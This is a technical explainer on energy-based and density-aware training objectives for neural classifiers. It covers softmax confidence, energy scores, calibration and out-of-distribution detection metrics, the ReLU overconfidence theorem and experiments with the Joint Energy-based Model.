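# Training classifiers to be less certain on inputs unlike their training data: energy-based and density-aware objectives

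## Confidence, energy and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and output a probability for each class. These probabilities always add up to one, so a network with the classes cat, dog and rabbit must divide all its probability among those three even when the input is a truck, and it often assigns most of it to one of them. One family of remedies adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, so that the network's certainty depends on how probable the input is under the training data. The number used to indicate this is usually called energy, a term borrowed from physics.

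### From logits to probabilities

Suppose the three-animal network receives a photograph of a cat. Its last layer outputs three raw scores, the logits: say 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for rabbit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k | x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

Here x is the input and fₖ(x) is the logit of class k. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network's confidence is the largest of these, 0.84.

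Predictive entropy, −Σₖ p(k | x) log p(k | x), measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. With natural logarithms it is 0.52 here. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability and log 3, about 1.10, if all three were equally probable. Confidence depends only on the top class's probability, so predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.04.

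Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 3 from each score in the example gives 1, −1 and −2 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### What ordinary training leaves open

Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. The cat photograph contributes 0.17, but would contribute 3.17 if its label were "rabbit". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the loss can keep falling after the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, because higher confidence in those correct answers still lowers it.

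Training pushes confidence up on the training examples and applies no direct pressure on other inputs. If two networks trained on animal photographs give the same outputs on every training example, they have the same loss, whatever they output for trucks. Their outputs for trucks are a by-product of the architecture and of the features that happened to help classify the animals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. If the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one or the other, because the task didn't reward learning the features that distinguish airplanes from both.

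*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier, a very common kind of network, approaches full confidence as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. Each ReLU unit outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top logit and the others grows linearly with the multiplier, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in that region.

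Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data, does not help, because the gap between the logits still grows without limit after the division. However, Hein and colleagues also proved that networks built from radial basis functions, whose response fades with distance from stored training points, approach equal class probabilities far from those points. The ReLU theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, so experiments must determine whether classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar images.

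### Energy, and what a regulariser adds

An energy-based model gives every possible input a single number E(x) and defines a probability density from it:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Low energy means high density. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the densities sum to one. For colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels per colour, that sum has roughly 10 to the power 7,398 terms, so nobody can compute it directly. Song and Kingma (2021) explain in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* that not requiring a computable Z allows a much wider choice of functions for E but makes training particularly difficult. Comparing two inputs is still easy, because Z cancels when the density at a is divided by the density at b, leaving exp(E(b) − E(a)).

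An ordinary classifier already contains a candidate for E. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, read it off the logits:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

The energy is minus the log of the softmax denominator. For the cat photograph, it is −log 64.7, or −4.17. Subtracting 3 from every logit raises it to −1.17 but leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so a rise in energy need not make the prediction less certain. Standard training makes no use of this freedom to shift all the logits by the same amount, but Grathwohl and colleagues use it to build a density model inside the classifier.

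*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which energy distinguishes a familiar input from an unfamiliar one more clearly than confidence does. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. If these are read as densities, the CIFAR-10 image is about 60 times as probable as the house number. Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of training data as a side effect, since it raises the logit of the correct class and that logit dominates the sum. The argument supports only a tendency, because the loss depends on differences between logits and does not fix their overall level.

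An energy-based regulariser tries to supply the missing instruction. The new loss is

cross-entropy + λ × energy term

where λ is a number that sets how much the second part counts. In plain words, the second part penalises the network when training inputs have high energy, or when some other set of inputs has low energy. Those other inputs, the negative samples, stand in for everything unfamiliar. Some methods generate them from the model by Langevin sampling (also SGLD), which starts from an arbitrary input and repeatedly steps towards lower energy while adding noise. Others use auxiliary outliers, a separate collection of data unlike the training classes. Liu and colleagues chose outliers, with one energy threshold for each side, so that an input already on the right side of its threshold costs nothing. Either way, the term acts directly only where there are training inputs or negative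 samples, and its effect on the rest of the input space again depends on how the network generalises.

If calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) improves after adding an energy term, density information may not be the cause. In *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, Joo and Chung (2020) penalised large logits without modelling the inputs or using outliers. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, four versions of the penalty cut the calibration error of a standard image network from 13.95% to between 4.67% and 7.77%. A fair test of an energy term therefore needs a comparison with a similarly simple penalty.

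### Kinds of shift and kinds of uncertainty

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. An input can be OOD because of semantic shift, which means it belongs to none of the known classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. An input can also be OOD because of covariate shift, which means it belongs to a known class but looks different from the training examples, as when the three-animal network receives a blurred photograph or a cartoon of a cat.

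No answer is right for the selfie, so the classifier should reject it or at least spread its probabilities out. It should still classify the blurred cat correctly, with a confidence that reflects how often it succeeds on blurred pictures. For this reason *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining detectors, counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution and reserves OOD detection for new classes. However, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods rely heavily on covariate shift, though they are meant to detect semantic shift, and so they easily reject unusual-looking inputs from familiar classes.

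A second distinction is between two reasons for being unsure. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts guessing a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but studying the coin would not improve the guess about the toss. Uncertainty about the toss is called aleatoric, and in classification it comes from noisy labels or overlapping classes. Uncertainty about the word is called epistemic and comes from a lack of knowledge. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together, epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate.

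A softmax output alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. Probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog may mean that the picture is ambiguous and human labellers would split evenly over it, or that the training data contained nothing like it. Energy is appealing as a second number because it might be low for the ambiguous but familiar picture and high for the unfamiliar one.

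The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the standard view contains contradictions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the distribution the model encounters in use reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained another way removes it. Similarly, a million more photographs of cats and dogs may not reduce a classifier's uncertainty about airplanes. Li and colleagues make a related objection to Bayesian methods, which express epistemic uncertainty as doubt about the network's parameters. That doubt vanishes with unlimited training data, but the classifier can still be given images of airplanes, which it was never trained on. "Lack of data" therefore has to mean lack of data near the input in question, which is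 what a density is supposed to measure.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a classifier is from being calibrated. Guo and colleagues compute a version of it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions.

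Here are ten predictions from the three-animal network in two bins.

| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40, 0.44, 0.46, 0.50 | 0.45 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.82, 0.86, 0.88, 0.92, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.90 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

ECE = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.16

The network is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and badly overconfident in the upper one. Real evaluations use more predictions and more bins, commonly 15.

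ECE is an average, and a useless classifier can score well on it. If the three animals are equally common, a classifier that ignores the photograph and always assigns each class a probability of one third is right a third of the time, so its ECE is zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about predictors that output only the base rate.

### Measuring detection

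OOD detection uses a score that should be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. The score can be the classifier's confidence or the negative of its energy. AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, so random guessing gives 0.5. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.5, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83.

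FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. A detector can look strong on AUROC and weak on FPR95, or the reverse. Hein and colleagues trained a network on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and used its confidence to detect CIFAR-10 images, which show animals and vehicles. The AUROC was 0.938, which looks strong, but the FPR95 was 34.8%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues found that scores computed from logits, including energy, had an average FPR95 above 60%.

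### Why calibration on familiar data is no guide

ECE on an ordinary test set covers only inputs from the training distribution. If a classifier with an ECE of zero on cats, dogs and rabbits changed its output for trucks from one third for each class to 0.99 for "dog", its ECE on the animals would still be zero. Conversely, AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring every confidence would leave both unchanged but ruin the classifier's calibration.

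The SVHN network classified 96.5% of new house numbers correctly, with an average confidence of 0.980, about 1.5 percentage points above its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images, where no digit is the right answer, its average confidence was still 0.732. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits would have given a confidence of 0.1.

Covariate shift also breaks the link. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained image networks on satellite and aerial pictures, where the average ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04. Under moderate simulated cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 and ECE rose above 0.2 for all but one network. The networks' ECE rankings on clear and cloudy pictures were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). The correlation is imprecise because it comes from only 16 networks, but the same decay appeared with sensor noise and motion blur.

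*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image networks tend to be underconfident on familiar ImageNet pictures, whereas the older literature might suggest overconfidence. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt, one of these networks. But corrupting the images raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence. A correction fitted to clean pictures removes that underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the rise. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another recent network, by 0.034.

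## Mathematical analysis: when higher energy means a less certain prediction

A training step can raise an input's energy by lowering all its logits equally, which does not change the class probabilities. It can also lower the largest logit more than the others, which spreads the probabilities out. Most steps do some of both, and the proportions determine whether an energy-based loss term also makes the classifier less certain.

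### Shifting every logit

As the cat photograph showed, subtracting the same number from every logit raises the energy and leaves the class probabilities unchanged. If the number is c, each exponential shrinks by the factor exp(−c), so

−log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x) − c) = E(x) + c

Subtracting a constant c from every logit raises the energy by exactly c but doesn't change the softmax confidence. Suppose a network gives a photograph the logits 8, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and rabbit. Its energy is about −8.0 and its confidence is 0.997. Subtracting 6 from each logit gives 2, −4 and −5, which raises the energy to about −2.0 and leaves the confidence at 0.997.

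*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) proves both halves of this as separate propositions. Since c can be any number, any energy can occur with any achievable confidence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), a paper on temperature scaling, proves that replacing the logits with the logs of the class probabilities leaves the softmax output unchanged at every temperature. The resulting network makes the same predictions as the original, with the same loss and calibration. But the exponentials of its outputs sum to one, so its energy is zero at every input and therefore carries no information.

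It helps to split the energy into two parts. Each logit equals log p(k | x) − E(x), and averaging this over the classes gives

E(x) = average of log p(k | x) − average of fₖ(x)

The first part depends only on the class probabilities and the second only on the overall level of the logits. For the logits 8, 2 and 1, the first part is −4.34 and the second is −3.67. The shift leaves the first part unchanged and raises the second to +2.33.

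### Why raising energy usually flattens the prediction

The derivative of energy with respect to logit k is −p(k | x). This is because the gradient of log Σₖ exp fₖ is the softmax, a standard result that *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) restates for language models. Energy therefore rises fastest when each logit falls in proportion to its class's probability.

For the photograph above, a step of size 3 in logit space lowers the cat logit by 2.99 and each of the others by less than 0.01. Repeating the step gives the following results.

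| Steps taken | Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | Energy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0, 2.0, 1.0 | −8.0 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 5.0, 2.0, 1.0 | −5.1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.2, 1.9, 0.9 | −2.9 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 | −1.8 | 0.37 |

The final energy is close to the −2.0 that the shift produced, but the confidence is 0.37 instead of 0.997. (The third step is large enough to overshoot, so dog ends slightly ahead of cat. Smaller steps would have kept the order.)

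The same thing happens from any starting point. Under small steps, the gap between the top logit and logit k closes at a rate equal to the difference between their probabilities. That difference is never negative, so confidence cannot rise. In this example, confidence falls slowly at first, by about 0.003 per unit of step, because the top logit's lead of 6 leaves the softmax almost saturated. Once all the probabilities are equal, the logits fall by equal amounts, so raising the energy further doesn't change the probabilities.

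Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, applied this reasoning to the two-threshold energy loss of Liu and colleagues. On an outlier, the loss lowers the largest logits most strongly, so Zhang and colleagues infer that a network close to convergence will give outliers high-entropy predictions. A bound proved for methods that maximise entropy directly links better detection to worse accuracy on altered inputs, and they use this inference to extend the bound to energy training. But the loss stops raising an outlier's energy once it reaches the outlier threshold. With a threshold of −5, training on the photograph above would stop with the confidence still above 0.9. So how flat the predictions become depends on where the threshold lies relative to the network's starting energies.

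The table also treats the logits as if training could move each one directly. Training actually changes weights, which many inputs share. In most classifiers, the last layer computes each logit by multiplying a vector of features by that class's weight vector. If only this layer trains, an energy step on one input lowers its logits in proportion to their probabilities, as in the table. If earlier layers train too, the features also move, mainly against the top class's weight vector, and the other logits fall or rise depending on how closely their weight vectors align with that one. If all the weight vectors have a large component in common, the logits drop almost together.

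A network can even learn a feature that is active only on outliers and has the same negative weight for every class. This feature would raise the energy of outliers as far as the loss requires without changing their class probabilities. The possibility matters in practice because image experiments have found random noise with both high energy and high confidence. A training step on an outlier also changes the logits of any familiar input with similar features.

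### Lowering energy on the training data

Many energy regularisers also lower the energy of training inputs, which makes predictions on them more certain. By the same derivative, a step that lowers energy raises each logit in proportion to its class's probability, so the top logit gains most. For the earlier cat photograph, with logits 4, 2 and 1, one step of size 1 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.92.

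The labels play no part in that step. If the network wrongly favours "dog" for a picture of a cat, lowering the energy raises the dog logit most. The cross-entropy part of the loss works against this, and the sum of the two parts shows the balance. For an input whose correct class is y,

cross-entropy + λE(x) = −f_y(x) + (1 − λ) log Σₖ exp fₖ(x)

At λ = 1 the second term disappears, and the loss falls as the correct class's logit rises, regardless of the other logits. For any positive λ, adding c to every logit reduces the loss by λc, so the loss has no minimum. An energy term of this kind therefore needs something to limit the logits, such as a threshold that switches the term off once the energy is low enough.

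Grathwohl and colleagues instead maximise the likelihood of the training inputs, which supplies its own counterweight. For a training input x, the gradient with respect to the network's weights is

gradient of log p(x) = average gradient of E over samples from the model − gradient of E(x)

Following this gradient lowers the energy of the training input and raises the energy of the model's samples. An equal shift in the energy of every input cancels between the two terms. In logit space, the training input's prediction becomes sharper and the samples' predictions become flatter. If the samples resemble the training data, the two effects largely offset each other.

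This matters for calibration because a network that is overconfident on familiar images needs to make less certain predictions on them, and lowering their energy makes those predictions more certain. If an energy method reduces overconfidence on familiar data, the improvement must therefore come from another source, such as samples that resemble the training images or a general restraint on the weights.

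### How energy and confidence rank inputs differently

The largest class probability is exp f_max(x), where f_max is the largest logit, divided by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is exp(−E(x)), so taking logs gives

log maxᵧ p(y | x) = E(x) + f_max(x)

Here are three inputs for which the two scores disagree.

| Logits | Energy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | −10.3 | 0.73 |
| 8, 2, 1 | −8.0 | 0.997 |
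| 2, −4, −5 | −2.0 | 0.997 |

An energy-based detector would rank the first input as the most familiar and the third as the least. A confidence-based detector would reject the first input before the other two, which it would score equally. The first input could be a picture of an animal that looks like both a cat and a dog, with many features that the network has learned well.

Liu and colleagues derive the identity to argue that confidence is a biased score, unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a larger top logit, so the two terms on the right side of the identity move in opposite directions and partly cancel.

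The negative energy equals the top logit minus the log of the confidence. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same split, writing the energy score as the top logit plus a remainder that is never negative. The remainder is at most the log of the number of classes, or about 2.3 for ten classes. Energy therefore mostly measures how high the top logit is, while confidence measures how far it leads the others. Algebra alone can't determine which of these better separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, so that has to be tested empirically.

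Liu and colleagues' results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier favour energy over confidence, though less uniformly than the argument suggests. Replacing confidence with energy lowered FPR95 on all six sets of unfamiliar images, cutting the average from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and confidence had the higher AUROC on house numbers and textures.

### Whether a classifier's energy tracks input density

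Liu and colleagues also describe energy as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the input". A recent version of this claim comes from Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*. Their proposition states that energy is a valid measure of epistemic uncertainty because it is linear in the negative log of the "model-implied" density. The algebra is a single line. With p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z,

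−log p(x) = E(x) + log Z

and log Z is the same for every input.

This is correct, but it holds for any energy function with a finite Z, even one unrelated to the training data. The network that outputs log-probabilities has an energy of zero everywhere, so its implied density is uniform, and an image of static is as probable as a photograph of a cat. Its cross-entropy loss is still the same as the original network's, because shifting all the logits at an input by the same amount doesn't change the loss, and the shift can differ from input to input. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't encourage the implied density to match the density of the data, whereas the likelihood term that Grathwohl and colleagues add does.

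In practice, the way networks train restricts this freedom, though it does not turn energy into a density estimate. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is p(k | x) − 1 for the correct class and p(k | x) for every other class. These sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the changes to the classes' last-layer weight vectors therefore cancel, and the average of those vectors stays where it was at the start of training. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, then shrinks that average towards zero. (Optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately do not preserve the cancellation exactly.)

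If the average logit is close to zero at every input, the split given earlier makes energy roughly equal to the average log-probability of the classes. Energy is then a summary of the softmax output, as confidence is, but it depends heavily on the smallest probabilities. Two predictions with confidence 0.99 can have very different energies if one gives the remaining classes a probability of a thousandth each and the other gives most of them a billionth. So energy can be a useful score for an ordinary classifier even when it contains no information about density beyond what is in the class probabilities.

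Experiments by Akhavan Attar and colleagues fit this reading. The researchers studied conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. They measured an image's difficulty by how far down the network ranked the correct class. One network trained on CIFAR-100 had a confidence of 1.0 on an easy image and 0.998 on an image whose correct class it ranked 27th. The images' energies were −32.49 and −14.08. Across the test set, energy rose with difficulty.

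Akhavan Attar and colleagues then used energy to adjust how readily a label enters the set, with a stricter threshold for low-energy images. With one common scoring rule, the average set on CIFAR-100 shrank from 8.17 labels to 6.18 at the 95% level but stayed at 3.13 at the 90% level. The guarantee depends on held-out data and holds regardless of what energy measures. The smaller sets are evidence that energy helps predict difficulty that the scoring rule misses, but they do not test whether energy measures density.

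The paper also states a theorem that average energy rises strictly with difficulty for a classifier trained to convergence. The loss alone cannot guarantee this, since the log-probability network reaches the same loss with zero energy at every level of difficulty, so the theorem must rely on some further property of trained networks. All the images in the difficulty comparison came from the known classes, so high energy marked hard but familiar images as well as unfamiliar ones. This weakens the hope that energy would be high only for new kinds of images and stay low for ambiguous images of known classes.

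### Far from the training data

The theorem of Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks gives the clearest case of energy and confidence coming apart. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a ray. The ray must end in one of the network's finitely many linear regions, because they are convex and a straight line cannot re-enter one that it has left. There, every logit is a straight line in α:

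fₖ(αx) = sₖα + aₖ

If class m has the largest slope, its probability is

1 / (1 + Σ exp((sₖ − sₘ)α + aₖ − aₘ))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every sₖ − sₘ is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1. The exceptions are rays on which two classes tie for the largest slope, and under the theorem's condition these make up a negligible share of all directions.

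Confidence depends on the differences between the slopes, but energy depends on the largest slope itself. The remainder in the energy score approaches zero as the gap between the top logit and the others grows, so E(αx) is close to −(sₘα + aₘ) far along the ray. Energy therefore falls without limit if the largest slope is positive, rises without limit if it is negative, and approaches a constant if it is zero. For example, when the intercepts are zero, slopes of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as slopes of −1, −2 and −3. At α = 5, the confidence is 0.993 in both cases, but the energy is −10.0 in the first and 5.0 in the second.

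Ordinary training tends to make energy fall with distance from the training data. If the average logit is zero at every input, the logits' slopes also average zero, so the largest one must be positive. The classifier then becomes more confident far from the training data, and its lower energy implies that those inputs are more familiar. In the master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) observed this in a small ReLU network that classified points from three clusters in a plane. Both the confidence and the implied density rose with distance from the clusters.

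Elflein trained a network with the two-threshold energy loss, using random noise as outliers, and it also assigned higher density to inputs further from its training data. Elflein points out that if density keeps rising in an unbounded space, Z is infinite and the energy does not define a probability distribution. Images have bounded pixel values, so Z is finite, but the implied density can still be highest far from any real photograph.

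Elflein also proves that a change of architecture can force energy to rise. If a ReLU comes just before the last layer and all the last layer's weights are negative, then every logit falls as the features grow, and energy goes to infinity along any ray on which the features keep growing. Elflein tested this constraint on a CIFAR-10 model trained both to classify and to fit a density. The unfamiliar inputs were images of house numbers with pixel values of up to 255, not rescaled to the training range. With the constraint, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting these inputs rose from 30.7 to 100, a perfect score.

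The constraint makes energy more useful for detecting distant inputs, but it does not make predictions on those inputs less certain. The slopes are all negative but still differ from one another, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies as before and confidence approaches 1.

To make high energy imply low confidence, the rule that turns logits into probabilities has to depend on their level. Elflein proposes a model that adds 1 to each exponential:

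p(k | x) = (1 + exp fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ (1 + exp fⱼ(x))

The logits 8, 2 and 1 now give a confidence of 0.996. Subtracting 6 from each lowers it to 0.81, and subtracting another 6 lowers it to 0.34, close to an even split among three classes. With K classes, confidence cannot exceed (1 + exp(−E))/(K + exp(−E)), so here a high enough energy guarantees an uncertain prediction. However, the overall level of the logits now also affects calibration on familiar inputs. Elflein found the model badly underconfident on some datasets and traced the problem to this level being unconstrained.

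Penalising certainty directly, rather than through energy, avoids the problem of shifts but not the problem of distance. Hein and colleagues had trained networks to give uniform predictions on random noise. Elflein thought this inefficient, because much of the noise would land where entropy was already high, and instead used Langevin sampling to find points with low entropy. The samples started at random points with coordinates between −10 and 10 and moved towards lower predictive entropy rather than lower energy. Training then maximised the entropy at the points they reached.

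Within the region that the samples covered, the network was confident only near its training data, as intended. When Elflein plotted a wider area, confidence rose back towards 1. The evidence is two plots from one network, but the theorem predicts this result. A finite number of samples can flatten predictions where they land, but beyond them the network's outputs continue in straight lines, and any difference in slope eventually pushes confidence towards 1. Only exactly equal slopes would prevent this, and Hein and colleagues call it "completely open" how training could enforce them.

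To measure how far away the problem begins for image networks, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by growing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Training the network to have low confidence on noise images, including the worst nearby variants of each, raised the median to 45.3. For CIFAR-100, the same training left the median factor at 9.9.

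Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images, because their pixel values are out of range. Hein and colleagues therefore also moved them back into the valid range and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%. On CIFAR-10, 99.9% did with ordinary training and 3.4% with noise training. Noise training helped much less on house numbers, where 50.2% of the images stayed above 95%. Training on negative samples can thus reduce false certainty inside a bounded space, where the theorem does not rule this out, but the reduction varies widely between datasets.

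## Image experiments that fit a density inside the classifier

Cross-entropy doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits, so a network can use that level to represent a density. The best-known attempt to do this is the Joint Energy-based Model (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues trained on small photographs in 2019. JEM's classifier generates its own negative samples, so it needs no outliers or second network.

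### How JEM trains

JEM treats each logit as the log-probability of an input together with a label, up to a constant:

p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

Summing over the labels gives the density exp(−E(x))/Z, with the same energy as before. Dividing the joint probability by that density gives back the ordinary softmax. The log-probability of a labelled photograph therefore splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

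Maximising the first part is ordinary cross-entropy training. Maximising the second part follows the likelihood gradient, which lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of samples from the model. Z cancels in the softmax, so the first part can be computed exactly, while the second depends on approximate samples. Grathwohl and colleagues chose this split to keep sampling errors out of the classification term. When they instead split the joint probability into the probability of a label and the probability of an image given that label, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1%.

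One training step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled images and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Draw starting images from a replay buffer, which stores 10,000 images left over from earlier steps. With a probability of 5%, start from uniform random noise instead.
3. Move each starting image 20 times towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time.
4. Change the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, lower the energy of the training images and raise the energy of the moved images.
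5. Put the moved images back in the buffer.

The buffer saves time because chains that continued from it needed only 20 moves per training step to keep training stable, while chains that started from noise needed at least 80. It also had an odd side effect on CIFAR-10, where images early in their chains almost always looked like frogs and images late in their chains almost always looked like cars. The network had tied an image's content to its age in the buffer, which is unrelated to the distribution of photographs.

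JEM's sampler also only loosely follows Langevin sampling, which draws from exp(−E)/Z if the variance of the noise equals the step size, the steps shrink on a suitable schedule and the chain runs indefinitely. Grathwohl and colleagues used a fixed step size of 2, which calls for noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 on pixels that run from −1 to 1, but their noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. With noise that weak, the corresponding long-run density would be proportional to exp(−20,000 E) rather than exp(−E). Twenty large steps do not reach any long-run density, so the number is only a rough guide, but it suggests that differences in JEM's energy are not on the scale of a log-density. In *JEM++*, a later version of the method, Yang and Ji (2021) ignore the noise in their analysis and treat the sampler as an approximate search for the lowest energy.

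### A reversed sign in the printed algorithm

Anyone who implements JEM from the paper's pseudocode will train it backwards. The pseudocode defines the generative loss as

L_gen = log Σₖ exp fₖ(x) − log Σₖ exp fₖ(x̂)

where x is a training image and x̂ a sample, and then adds L_gen to the cross-entropy. Each term is a negative energy, so L_gen equals E(x̂) − E(x). Minimising it lowers the energy of the sample and raises the energy of the training image, which is the opposite of the likelihood gradient that the same paper gives earlier. The sampler already looks for low energy, so training would then reinforce whatever the sampler found instead of correcting it.

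The correct loss subtracts L_gen, as it does in Knopov's (2026) replication, *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since a network trained with that sign would be unlikely to have generated the recognisable animals and vehicles that Grathwohl and colleagues show. A formula for the likelihood gradient in *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar sign reversal, so it is safer to derive the sign than to copy it.

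### Accuracy and calibration

JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard network of the same family. Most of the gap came from leaving out batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using the statistics of each batch. Ordinary training without it reached 93.6%, so fitting the density lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. On house numbers, fitting the density did not measurably lower accuracy (96.7% for JEM, 96.6% for ordinary training without batch normalisation).

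Grathwohl and colleagues focused their calibration test on CIFAR-100, where classifiers make more mistakes. JEM was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.2% for the same architecture trained normally. The normally trained network was highly overconfident, whereas they describe JEM as "nearly perfectly calibrated". Its ECE was 4.87%, a figure Yang and Ji also quote.

That description is generous, since Joo and Chung's best penalty on large logits reached an ECE of 4.67% on the same dataset without a density model. The two experiments used different networks, so their results don't show which method is better, but an ECE of this size evidently doesn't require one. Grathwohl and colleagues did not include such a penalty as a control. They point out that JEM needs no extra data, whereas corrections fitted after training need a held-out set.

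A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the density term helps. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell to 78.0% for ordinary training and 74.9% for JEM. Grathwohl and colleagues then gave JEM the rest of the training images without labels, which only the density term can use. Calibration improved noticeably, but accuracy did not.

The negative samples are a plausible source of JEM's improved calibration, because they look like CIFAR images and flatter predictions on them may carry over to real ones. Lowering the energy of training images cannot explain the improvement, since that sharpens predictions. Grathwohl and colleagues did not test the effect of the negative samples separately, for example by using less realistic ones.

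### Detection depends on which score is used

Grathwohl and colleagues tested three detection scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10: the model's density (which ranks inputs in the same order as negative energy), its confidence, and a new score based on how steeply the density changes. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Unfamiliar images | Standard network, confidence | JEM, confidence | JEM, density | JEM, gradient norm |
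|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
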